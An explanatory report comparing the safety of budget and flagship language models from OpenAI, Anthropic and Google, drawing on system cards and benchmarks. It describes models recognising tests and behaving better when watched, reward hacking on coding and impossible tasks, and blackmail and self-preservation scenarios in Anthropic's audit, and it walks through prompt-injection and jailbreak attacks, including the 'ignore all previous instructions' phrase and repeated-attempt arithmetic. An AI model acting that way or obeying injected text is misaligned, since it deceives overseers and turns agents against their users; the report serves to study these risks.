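# How Safe Cheap AI Models Are Compared with Flagship Models from the Same Provider

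## What budget and flagship tiers are, and how their safety is measured

AI companies sell their language models in tiers. The flagship is the most capable model a company offers in a generation, and the budget tier consists of small, fast, low-priced models. Developers reach both through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model, and they pay by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google (the maker of Gemini) all sell this way. A company's budget and flagship models may not be equally safe, and far more people have access to the budget ones.

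### The current ranges and their prices

OpenAI has four tiers, which from highest to lowest are Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), published in June, introduced Sol, Terra and Luna as lasting tiers that would advance on separate schedules. Sol was the flagship then. In September OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra above it, so readers who see "Sol" in a safety document have to check the generation number to know whether it means the top model or the second. The current models also differ in age. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the newest Astra and Sol to 17 November. The current Terra belongs to GPT-6.1, and Luna is still the GPT-6 model, whose launch was reported on 22 September in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

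Anthropic's tiers are Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Its *Models overview* recommends Opus 5.5 for most work and Fable 5.2 for the most demanding reasoning and for long-running agents.

Google is changing how it names its models. Older models are called Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, while fourth-generation models are named after chemical elements. Google released Argon first, in late September 2026. Carbon, now the flagship, followed on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, and Google announced the end of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google still sells Flash and Flash-Lite models from earlier generations, so the cheapest Gemini model is also one of the oldest.

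| Provider | Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
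| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (from 1 December 2026) | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon (from 1 December 2026) | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 7.50 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December 2026) | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The OpenAI prices come from Rojas and Franzen, except Terra's, which comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*. Anthropic's prices come from its own *Claude Platform*, where longer prompts to Haiku cost five times as much. For Google, Neon's price comes from Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*, Hydrogen's from ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, A Faster AI Model For Everyone* (2026), and the Flash models' from *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a page by the software vendor Morph.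 Carbon's price is less certain. Newsbricks' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon* lists Carbon at half price until 30 November and at $4 and $20 afterwards, but Morph's page lists the same prices and dates for Argon. The two models may share a price, or one of the outlets may have confused them.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the flagship costs 80 times as much per token as the budget model. The most expensive Gemini 4 model costs less than three times as much as the cheapest, Hydrogen. Hydrogen still costs fifteen times as much as Luna for input, and only Flash-Lite is priced similarly to Luna and Haiku.

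### Who meets the cheap tiers

Many people who use a budget model did not pick it. OpenAI serves Luna to free ChatGPT users, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. The Gemini app automatically gives free users Hydrogen when it is suitable, according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with faster AI execution*. Flagships are mostly for subscribers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans for that model.

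Businesses use cheap models for high-volume work. Anthropic recommends Haiku for classification, extraction and routing, and CNA also mentions live support, voice agents and in-app assistants. Google markets Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for high-volume agent tasks, translation and simple data processing. Customers using a support chat usually don't know which model is replying.

A budget model can also work under a larger one. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by opening files or running commands, and a subagent is an agent that takes on part of another agent's job. Anthropic lists subagents among Haiku's uses. In Antigravity, Google's coding environment, a feature called Orchestrator divides work between the flagship, Carbon, and the budget model, Hydrogen. According to Diario TI's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Carbon plans in a read-only phase, then Hydrogen edits the code, updates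 packages and runs the tests, and control returns to Carbon if something fails. Several Hydrogen agents can work on parts of one project at once (Kumari, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*). Google claims success rates close to Carbon's for 24% less of the user's quota. The division has a safety drawback. The cheaper model makes the changes and reads any text it encounters along the way, so the flagship's resistance to manipulation does little to protect those steps.

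### How companies make small models

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next token in a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters after each error. A network with fewer parameters needs less computation per token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run, but it generally learns less.

Distillation recovers some of the loss by training the small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. These outputs can be finished answers or the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The probabilities hold more information because they also include likely tokens that the teacher didn't output.

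Developers also give models safety training. They show the model examples of good refusals and good answers, then reward or penalise the model's own attempts. A small model needs its own safety training even if it has learned from a teacher model's outputs. If those outputs contain refusals, the small model may learn some of the tendency to refuse, but that tendency is not guaranteed to extend to requests unlike those in the training data.

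Outsiders mostly cannot tell which of these steps produced a given product, or in what proportion. Anthropic's overview lists price, relative speed, the amount of text each model can take in and similar specifications, but not parameter counts, teacher models or how much safety training each tier received. Jagran Josh describes Neon as adapted directly from Carbon but does not say how. Readers cannot infer the steps from the price either. Franzen reports that when OpenAI cut Luna's price in September, the company credited improvements in caching and in inference, the running of the finished model.

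### Safeguards in the model and around it

Model-level safety is how safely the model behaves because of its training, with outside filters switched off. System-level safeguards are the classifiers, monitoring, account checks and access limits that the provider adds around the deployed model. A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. A variant called an activation classifier reads the model's internal states while the model generates an answer, and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

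OpenAI describes safeguards at both levels for GPT-5.6. The model is trained to refuse prohibited cyber requests, including disguised ones. Classifiers check its output for cyber and biological misuse as it writes, and in higher-risk cases the system can pause until a larger reasoning model has reviewed the conversation. Flagged activity can lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI says the exact configuration depends on each model's capabilities, so Luna may not have the same protection as Sol.

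Two Anthropic models make it possible to separate the effect of a model's training from that of its safety filters. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same specifications and price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, but only Fable 5 includes safety classifiers, which are filters that can decline requests. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive cybersecurity. A test of Fable 5 as customers receive it measures training and classifiers together, so a high score could result from good classifiers even if the model itself is weak on safety. Providers publish such results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model (Google's shorter version is called a model card), and each figure needs a note of whether the filters were on.

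A second distinction, between what a model can do and what it will do, matters even more when the models differ in size. Suppose a budget model complies with half of all requests for help with a cyberattack, but the code it writes never works. The flagship complies with only one request in two hundred, but its code works. The budget model refuses far less often, yet the flagship is more dangerous, at least when an attacker is willing to ask two hundred times.

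Providers therefore measure ability separately and compare it with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold is called Critical. According to Help Net Security's summary, a model equipped with tools reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human involvement, or can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. A low price doesn't prove that a model falls below the threshold, since OpenAI classifies Terra, which costs $1 per million input tokens, as Critical.

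### What the tests count

The harmless-response rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers without giving anything harmful. A flat refusal counts, and so does a reply that helps only with a legitimate part of the request. Scores tend to be close to 100%, so the failure rate is more informative than the success rate. For example, a drop of half a percentage point, from 99.5% to 99%, doubles the number of harmful answers.

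Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. A model that refused everything would be useless despite having a perfect harmless-response rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Providers can also report over-refusal in ways that prevent comparison between tiers. According to Diario TI, Google acknowledges in Hydrogen's model card that unjustified refusals rose by 5.57 percentage points over Gemini 3.8 Flash, mainly on requests that mix text with other media. This figure compares Hydrogen with the previous fast model, but it doesn't show Hydrogen's over-refusal rate or whether that rate is higher than Carbon's.

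Jailbreaks and prompt injections each have their own tests. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that a user designs to get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. Testers report the attack success rate for both. Some measure the share of single attempts that work, while others measure the share of attacked tasks on which at least one attempt works. The per-task rate can be much higher for the same model.

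Prompt-injection resistance is measured by the same attack success rate, with a lower rate meaning greater resistance. Newsbricks reports a rate of 0% for Neon on a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. A 0% rate should be reported with the number of attempts, because even if none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. A low rate can also reflect a lack of capability. If a test counts only completed attacks, an agent passes when it follows the planted instruction but fails at the attacker's task. This makes small models look more resistant than they are, but the effect shrinks as they become more capable.

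### What repetition does to a small rate

Attackers seldom stop at one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take a flagship with a per-attempt rate of 2% and a budget model with 4%. Over 50 attempts:

- flagship: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%
- budget model: 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87%

Both models look robust against a single attempt, but a persistent attacker will probably succeed against either. They differ mostly in how many attempts this takes. The attacker reaches a 50% chance of success after about 17 attempts on the budget model and about 35 on the flagship, and by 200 attempts success is close to certain on both. Repeated attempts are also cheap. With 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per attempt, 50 attempts cost about 3.5 cents at Luna's prices and $2.80 at Astra's.

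Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. A 2% average may arise because the model always complies with two requests in a hundred and never with the other 98, in which case repeating the same request 50 times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once. Human attackers, though, learn from each refusal and change their approach, so their chances can rise with each attempt. Some find a universal jailbreak, which works across many different requests. Providers may also cut off a user through an account review after ten suspicious conversations, and their engineers can fix a weakness once they know of it. The formula helps explain why small rates matter, but a measured result for repeated attempts is better evidence wherever a provider publishes one.

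### Why compare siblings, and what still gets in the way

Safety results are harder to compare between companies because one company may permit an answer that another counts as harmful, and each writes its own test prompts. Two models from the same company mostly share a usage policy, and often graders and test prompts too. A gap between their results is therefore more likely to reflect the models themselves, though several other factors can still cause one.

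Release date is the most obvious confounder when comparing the safety of two tiers. A small model released later may benefit from better training methods than its larger sibling did. According to ETV Bharat, Google reports that Hydrogen scores 51 at its default setting on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, while Argon, a higher-tier model about six weeks older, scores 50. A newer, smaller model could likewise be safer than an older, larger one because of its release date.

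Reasoning effort, or how much a model reasons before it answers, can matter as much as the choice of model. On OpenAI's internal set of prompts that tend to induce errors, Terra's error rate is nearly four times as high at low effort (16.7%) as at maximum effort (4.3%), according to Help Net Security. These are general errors, not a direct measure of safety. The available settings also differ by tier. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Anthropic's default effort is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Haiku 5.5, so a test that leaves both at their defaults compares different effort levels as well as different models.

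As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, filters complicate comparisons between models. Testing a flagship with its classifiers on against a budget model that has none gives an accurate comparison of the products but a poor one of the models themselves. CNA reports that Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards against even a narrow set of high-risk cyber requests, so comparisons between Haiku generations can have the same problem.

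Test sets also change. Once most models score near 100%, a provider has good reason to use harder prompts, and the next model may then score lower without being less safe. When a flagship's scores come from one system card and the smaller model's come from another published a few months later, the prompts may differ even though the test has the same name.

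## GPT-4o mini and the small GPT-4.1 models, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July 2024 as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4o, its flagship at the time. GPT-4o mini cost developers 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) calculated that this was 33 times cheaper than GPT-4o for input and 25 times cheaper for output. GPT-4o mini also had a defence that GPT-4o lacked. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), the API version was the first model to use the instruction hierarchy, a training method that teaches a model whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

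### How the instruction hierarchy works

A language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of any web page it opens as one stream of text. Without special training, it may obey a command on the web page as readily as one from the developer. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), compares this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The paper proposes ranking messages by source. The system message, which sets the model's general instructions, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier outputs, and tool outputs such as search results. The developer writes the system message, so this version has no separate developer rank. Four-rank versions (system, developer, user, tool output) put the provider's rules above the developer's.

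The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A chatbot that a developer sets up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a user asks it to. If the user tells it to become a gardening adviser or to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise help.

Wallace and colleagues built different training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces placed at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To get realistic injections for web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train another model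 to write text that misled the original model, and planted that text in search results. The correct answer was the one the original model had given before the text was added.

The method treats every instruction in a web page or tool output as a conflict. This is simple but too strict for some agents, since a user may want an agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it.

### What it did for GPT-3.5

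"The Instruction Hierarchy" tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which GPT-4o mini later replaced in ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on hierarchy examples and general training data, and another on the general data alone. The copy trained on hierarchy examples was more robust on all the main tests, with the largest gain, 63%, in resisting attempts to extract the system message. Its robustness to jailbreaks, password extraction and injections through tools other than a browser also rose, by up to 34%, although the researchers had deliberately left these attacks out of the training data. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, with no extra training, worked much less well.

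General capabilities barely changed, but over-refusal rose on two sets of harmless prompts, one made up of requests that looked like jailbreaks and the other of ordinary questions about the system message. The researchers had designed both sets to provoke over-refusal and did not expect a noticeable effect in normal use. They also warned that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. Because they trained only GPT-3.5 Turbo, their results don't show whether small models learn the hierarchy better or worse than large ones.

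OpenAI did not explain why GPT-4o mini got the method first. Timing is probably part of the reason, since the paper came out in April and the GPT-4o version in use when GPT-4o mini launched dated from May, which left little time to include it. Staffing may have helped too, as OpenAI lists Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, among the leads of GPT-4o mini. The defence was also clearly needed in GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI marketed for customer-support chatbots and for applications that chain many model calls, both of which handle a lot of text from strangers.

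### The AgentDojo comparison

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had published no benchmark of GPT-4o mini's improved security. It also reported an unofficial test by Edoardo Debenedetti, who had led development of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks on AI agents.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing them within each setting gives 629 test cases. The attacker's text sits in material the agent reads while doing the user's task. Software then checks the final state of the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was met. The benchmark doesn't rely on a language model as judge because the attacker's text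 could fool the judge too.

In the main test, the planted text was made to look like a message from the user asking the agent to do another task first. This attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.69% of cases, plus or minus 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o mini did 20 percent better but does not say whether this is a relative improvement or a difference in percentage points. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o mini would be about 38% if the improvement is relative and about 28% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the attack still succeeded against the cheaper model in more than a quarter of cases.

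Some of the lowest attack success rates on AgentDojo came from weak agents. Cohere's Command R+ had a rate of 0.95%, but it completed only a quarter of the user tasks when nobody was attacking it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 8.43% and completed a third of the tasks without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

Lack of skill probably explains little of GPT-4o mini's result. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page gives GPT-4o a mean score of 0.445 and GPT-4o mini 0.416. The page doesn't define a correct response, but Command R+ comes last, so the score seems to depend more on completing tasks than on resisting attacks. If so, the two OpenAI models were similarly capable agents. The hierarchy training is the most likely cause of the remaining gap, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm this by testing a version of GPT-4o mini without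 it. A low attack success rate was also possible without this method. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a rate of 11.29% while completing 67% of the user tasks, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

The comparison also uses only one wording of the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues chose it because it had worked well in preliminary experiments, and they compared wordings in detail only on GPT-4o. There, the chosen wording succeeded in about 46% of cases, while three others each succeeded in fewer than 6%. Addressing the agent by another model's name or using the wrong name for the user cut the 46% rate to 23% or 24%. GPT-4o mini may have weaknesses that an attack developed on GPT-4o would miss.

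GPT-4o's rate also varied between studies. *CommandSans* (2025) reports 34.67% for an undefended GPT-4o on the same kind of attack, 13 points below the original figure. A 20-point advantage for GPT-4o mini would exceed that 13-point difference, but a 20% relative improvement, about 9.5 points, would not. *The Task Shield* (2024), which tested both models on AgentDojo with one trial per task, also describes GPT-4o as particularly vulnerable and attributes this to more capable models tending to be easier to attack.

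An attacker who adapts to a defence can do better than one who uses fixed wording. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, protected by an injection filter. The fixed attack never succeeded, but attacks generated to get past the filter succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

Press coverage of GPT-4o mini was more confident than these results justify. The Verge's headline, *OpenAI's latest model will block the 'ignore all previous instructions' loophole*, refers to the best-known injection, but that wording had succeeded in only 5.41% of AgentDojo cases against GPT-4o, which lacked the new training. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried common injection methods on GPT-4o mini and found that the instruction hierarchy made little difference. He concluded that system instructions are "still not a security boundary", as quoted by Willison in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy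 in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. This is compatible with Debenedetti's result, because a defence can stop many attacks and still be unsafe to rely on when one success is enough to leak a user's email.

### Harmful requests from the user

A later test of the pair, on the AgentHarm benchmark, gave the opposite ranking. The benchmark consists of multi-step agent tasks involving fraud, cybercrime, harassment and other harms, along with harmless counterparts. A Princeton leaderboard, *AgentHarm Benchmark*, lists one run for each model.

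| Measure | GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 47.16% | 16.48% |
| Harm score, all harmful tasks | 46.62% | 61.01% |
| Harm score, tasks not refused | 82.63% | 71.00% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Accuracy on harmless tasks | 82.71% | 74.08% |

GPT-4o mini refused about a third as often as GPT-4o. It was less effective at the harmful requests it accepted, but it accepted so many more that its overall harm score was still higher. Some of the gap may come from GPT-4o's extra four months of development, when OpenAI could have improved refusals. The leaderboard doesn't include the May version of GPT-4o used in AgentDojo.

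The hierarchy was unlikely to help much on AgentHarm, because the harmful request comes from the user and no lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher one. The model has to recognise that the request is harmful, which depends on other parts of its safety training. A developer who chose GPT-4o mini for its resistance to prompt injection could have got a model that was easier for the developer's own users to misuse.

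### Safety reports for the cheap models

When GPT-4o mini launched, neither it nor GPT-4o had a system card. GPT-4o had been available for two months, and OpenAI called its card "forthcoming" and planned to include details of testing by more than 70 outside experts. The launch post for GPT-4o mini had a short safety section but mentioned no card for that model. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o mini had the same built-in mitigations as GPT-4o and that it had assessed them with automated and human evaluations, but it gave no results. The AgentHarm refusal rates suggest that the same mitigations don't guarantee the same behaviour.

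The next cheap models had even less documentation. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for developers. The next day, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would have no separate system card. AllSides (2025) carries the same passage, so it does not independently confirm the statement. Amdo named only the largest of the three models, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to the two smaller ones.

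Critics in the AI research community accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was faster and better than GPT-4o but was not a frontier model, so it did not need the same safety reporting as more capable models. It also said that GPT-4.1 added no new kinds of input or output and no new ways of interacting with the model.

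OpenAI's argument is reasonable if a system card is meant to detect new dangerous abilities, since a weaker model is less likely to have them when a more capable one has already passed the tests. But the argument is harder to defend when the new models are compared with GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. Even GPT-4.1 mini performed about as well as GPT-4o at 83% lower cost, as *OpenAI unveils new model suite for developers* reports. OpenAI had planned a full card for that level of ability in 2024 but didn't publish one in 2025, when it cost much less and more people could afford to use it heavily.

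A system card can also report how often a model refuses harmful requests, is successfully jailbroken or follows instructions injected into its input. The critics' case is strongest on these measures, since a stronger model's results don't establish how a weaker one will perform. Developers using GPT-4.1 nano for high-volume classification had no system card with these figures for that model.

A small model could still get a safety report. In the same month, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* covered the flagship reasoning model o3 and the smaller o4-mini together, and concluded that neither reached the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

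### What replaced them

GPT-4o mini shows that a provider can give its cheap tier a new defence before its flagship. In 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT with GPT-4.1 mini, for both free and paying users, so a model without a system card of its own reached the general public. Other services have since begun to drop GPT-4o mini too. Roboflow, which hosts computer-vision tools, marks it as deprecated on its *GPT-4o mini* page and suggests GPT-5.6 Terra instead. OpenAI's current budget model, GPT-6 Luna, costs a third less for input than GPT-4o mini did.

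OpenAI has published joint reports for some later small models, including the GPT-5.6 tiers. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice model GPT-Live-1 and its mini version, which is the default for free users. Other researchers have also worked on the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists several benchmarks that measure how well models follow it, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training to five ranks.

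## Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 as a smaller, faster model than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 had a significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour (conduct the developer did not intend, such as deceiving a user or helping with a crime) than either larger model, and called it "by this metric, our safest model yet". In the same post, Anthropic assigned Haiku 4.5 to AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which has lighter protections than the ASL-3 standard applied to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, came out on 7 October 2026 with some of the protections that Haiku 4.5 lacked.

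### ASL-2 and ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets safety and security standards that get stricter as models' dangerous capabilities grow. ASL-2, the baseline, relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests, on a usage policy and on ordinary security for the model's parameters. ASL-3 added classifiers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with stronger security against theft of the parameters. These classifiers did not target scams or ordinary malware, so the two standards gave similar protection against most kinds of misuse.

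The main question in choosing a model's safety level was whether it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 says the company set out to confirm that the model was well short of that capability. It used only automated tests, without trials involving human participants or attack testing by outside experts. It mainly compared Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, an older mid-tier model classified as ASL-2.

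Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of the five biology evaluations. In another, which used long virology tasks, Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4 on one task (0.76 against 0.60) but much lower on a second (0.17 against 0.58). Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 could not do this work reliably. In the remaining evaluation, about DNA order screening, Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher than earlier models on the one criterion that none of them reliably passed.

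The policy also had a checkpoint for autonomy, which Anthropic measured with hard software-engineering problems. Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6% of them, almost the same as Sonnet 4 and below the 50% threshold. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 security challenges, and Sonnet 4 solved 22.

The alignment assessment measures how Haiku 4.5 tends to behave, while the ASL decision, which placed it under the lighter standard, depends on what the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals. For the capability tests, Anthropic included "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual training to refuse, and reported the highest score from any version, so the model's low rate of misaligned behaviour could not have lowered its ASL under this procedure.

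One result in the card raises some doubt about the lighter standard. When Haiku 4.5 gave a worse answer than other Claude models to a harmful question, the subject was usually scientific, such as biological or radiological weapons. It occasionally offered high-level information, apparently assuming the user was a student or researcher, where the older Haiku 3.5 simply refused. Anthropic judged the information far too general to be harmful and said it was working on the problem. But the ASL-3 classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 covered these same subjects, and Haiku 4.5 had no such protection, so the case for ASL-2 depended heavily on automated tests having measured its abilities correctly.

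### How the automated assessment works

The alignment result came from a system in which one language model, the auditor, tests another, the target, through conversation. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor. Researchers give the auditor a short description of a situation or a behaviour to look for, and it creates a scenario. It can write the target's system message, play the user, invent tools and supply their outputs. If one approach is unproductive, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A filter is meant to keep the scenarios realistic.

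Sonnet 4.5 also graded the 830 resulting conversations, scoring them from 0 to 100% on measures that included deceiving users, excessive flattery, cooperation with terrorism and attempts at self-preservation. The headline measure, "misaligned behaviour", covers both cooperation with human misuse and harmful actions that the tested model takes on its own initiative.

Each score is an average over all scenarios, including those in which the behaviour was unlikely to come up. If only 20 of the 830 conversations gave a model a real opportunity to resist being shut down, a model that resisted in all 20 would average 2.4%. Anthropic therefore warns that the scores are mostly uninformative as absolute rates, though they are useful for comparing models.

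The system card makes a more cautious claim than the launch post. It describes Haiku 4.5 as "slightly better" than Sonnet 4.5 on the headline measure, with no large differences on any individual measure. Anthropic thought a small real improvement was likely but was not confident enough to claim one. The launch post's "statistically significantly lower" can still be accurate, because statistical significance only accounts for chance variation between samples, not for a flaw in the evaluation that affects one model more than another.

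A further limitation is that Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and grader as well as one of the models compared. Blind spots are a bigger concern than a general preference for Claude models, which would not favour one Claude model over another. If Sonnet 4.5 fails to detect some kind of bad behaviour, it may neither probe for it nor mark it down, and models with similar training may share the fault.

### Signs that Haiku 4.5 recognised the tests

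Haiku 4.5 openly speculated about being tested in about 9% of the transcripts (roughly 75 conversations). That rate was somewhat higher than Sonnet 4.5's and more than three times Opus 4.1's. It was more than seven times Opus 4.1's in an earlier version of the audit, which lacked the realism filter and some related changes. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real user, so some of Haiku 4.5's advantage over Opus 4.1 could come from recognising tests more often.

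The 9% figure could also understate the effect. The speculation appeared mostly in scenarios that used more aggressive methods to draw out bad behaviour, where a model's score can fall the most. The figure also counts only suspicions that the model wrote down.

Test awareness made another set of results even less reliable. Anthropic has a suite of three elaborate scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly in them, but it showed so many signs of recognising all three as tests that Anthropic declined to publish full results. The company would have found bad behaviour in the suite worrying, but it took little reassurance from good behaviour.

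Researchers can sometimes get around this problem by examining a model's internal states instead of its words. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5, with encouraging results, but not for Haiku 4.5, because it wanted to focus that work on its most capable models. Anthropic argued that a hidden urgent problem was very unlikely, given the findings for Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.5's good record in use, and Haiku 4.5's more limited abilities. This argument is reasonable for severe harm, but it is weaker support for ranking Haiku 4.5 above Sonnet 4.5, because it assumes that the two models are alike internally.

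Anthropic described the alignment assessment as "somewhat lighter-weight" than earlier ones, because Haiku models are built for speed and low cost and this one did not advance the frontier. The company's cheapest current model therefore got its best alignment score from a less thorough assessment than the larger models received.

### Haiku 4.5 beside its siblings

The card also compares the models on refusals, agent tasks and reward hacking, which is finding a shortcut that meets a task's literal requirements but defeats its purpose. The table converts Anthropic's scores for blocking prompt injections into attack success rates. A dash means the card gives no result for that model on that test.

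| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.38% | 99.29% | 98.76% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Malicious coding requests refused, model alone | 69.39% | 66.94% | – |
| Permitted security requests assisted, model alone | 88.85% | 97.54% | – |
| Malicious coding requests refused, with added instructions | 99.17% | 95.51% | – |
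| Permitted security requests allowed, with added instructions | 87.71% | 100.00% | – |
| Injection success, computer use, no classifier | 27.8% | 22.0% | – |
| Injection success, computer use, with classifier | 7.6% | 17.4% | – |
| Injection success, email, Slack and documents | 7.5% | 8.0% | – |
| Injection success, command-line tools | 6.6% | 4.0% | – |
| Reward hacking, coding tasks that invite it | 6% | 1% | 14% |
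| Reward hacking, impossible tasks | 30% | 53% | 80% |
| Reward hacking, impossible tasks, with a warning | 23% | 20% | 45% |

On plain harmful requests, the failure rates of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were within each other's margin of error. Opus 4.1 failed about twice as often as Haiku 4.5 (1.24% against 0.62%), and their error ranges do not overlap. The difference may not be due to size, since Opus 4.1 was about ten weeks older. In conversations of up to 15 turns, Haiku 4.5 failed at most 5% of the time in any risk area, while Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some.

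Haiku 4.5's coding safety score depended heavily on the test. Its refusal rate was 100% on Anthropic's older set of malicious coding requests, but fell to 69% when the company wrote a harder set of 49 prompts on subjects such as malware and covert monitoring software. A companion set of 61 prompts covered sensitive but permitted work, such as testing a website for weaknesses.

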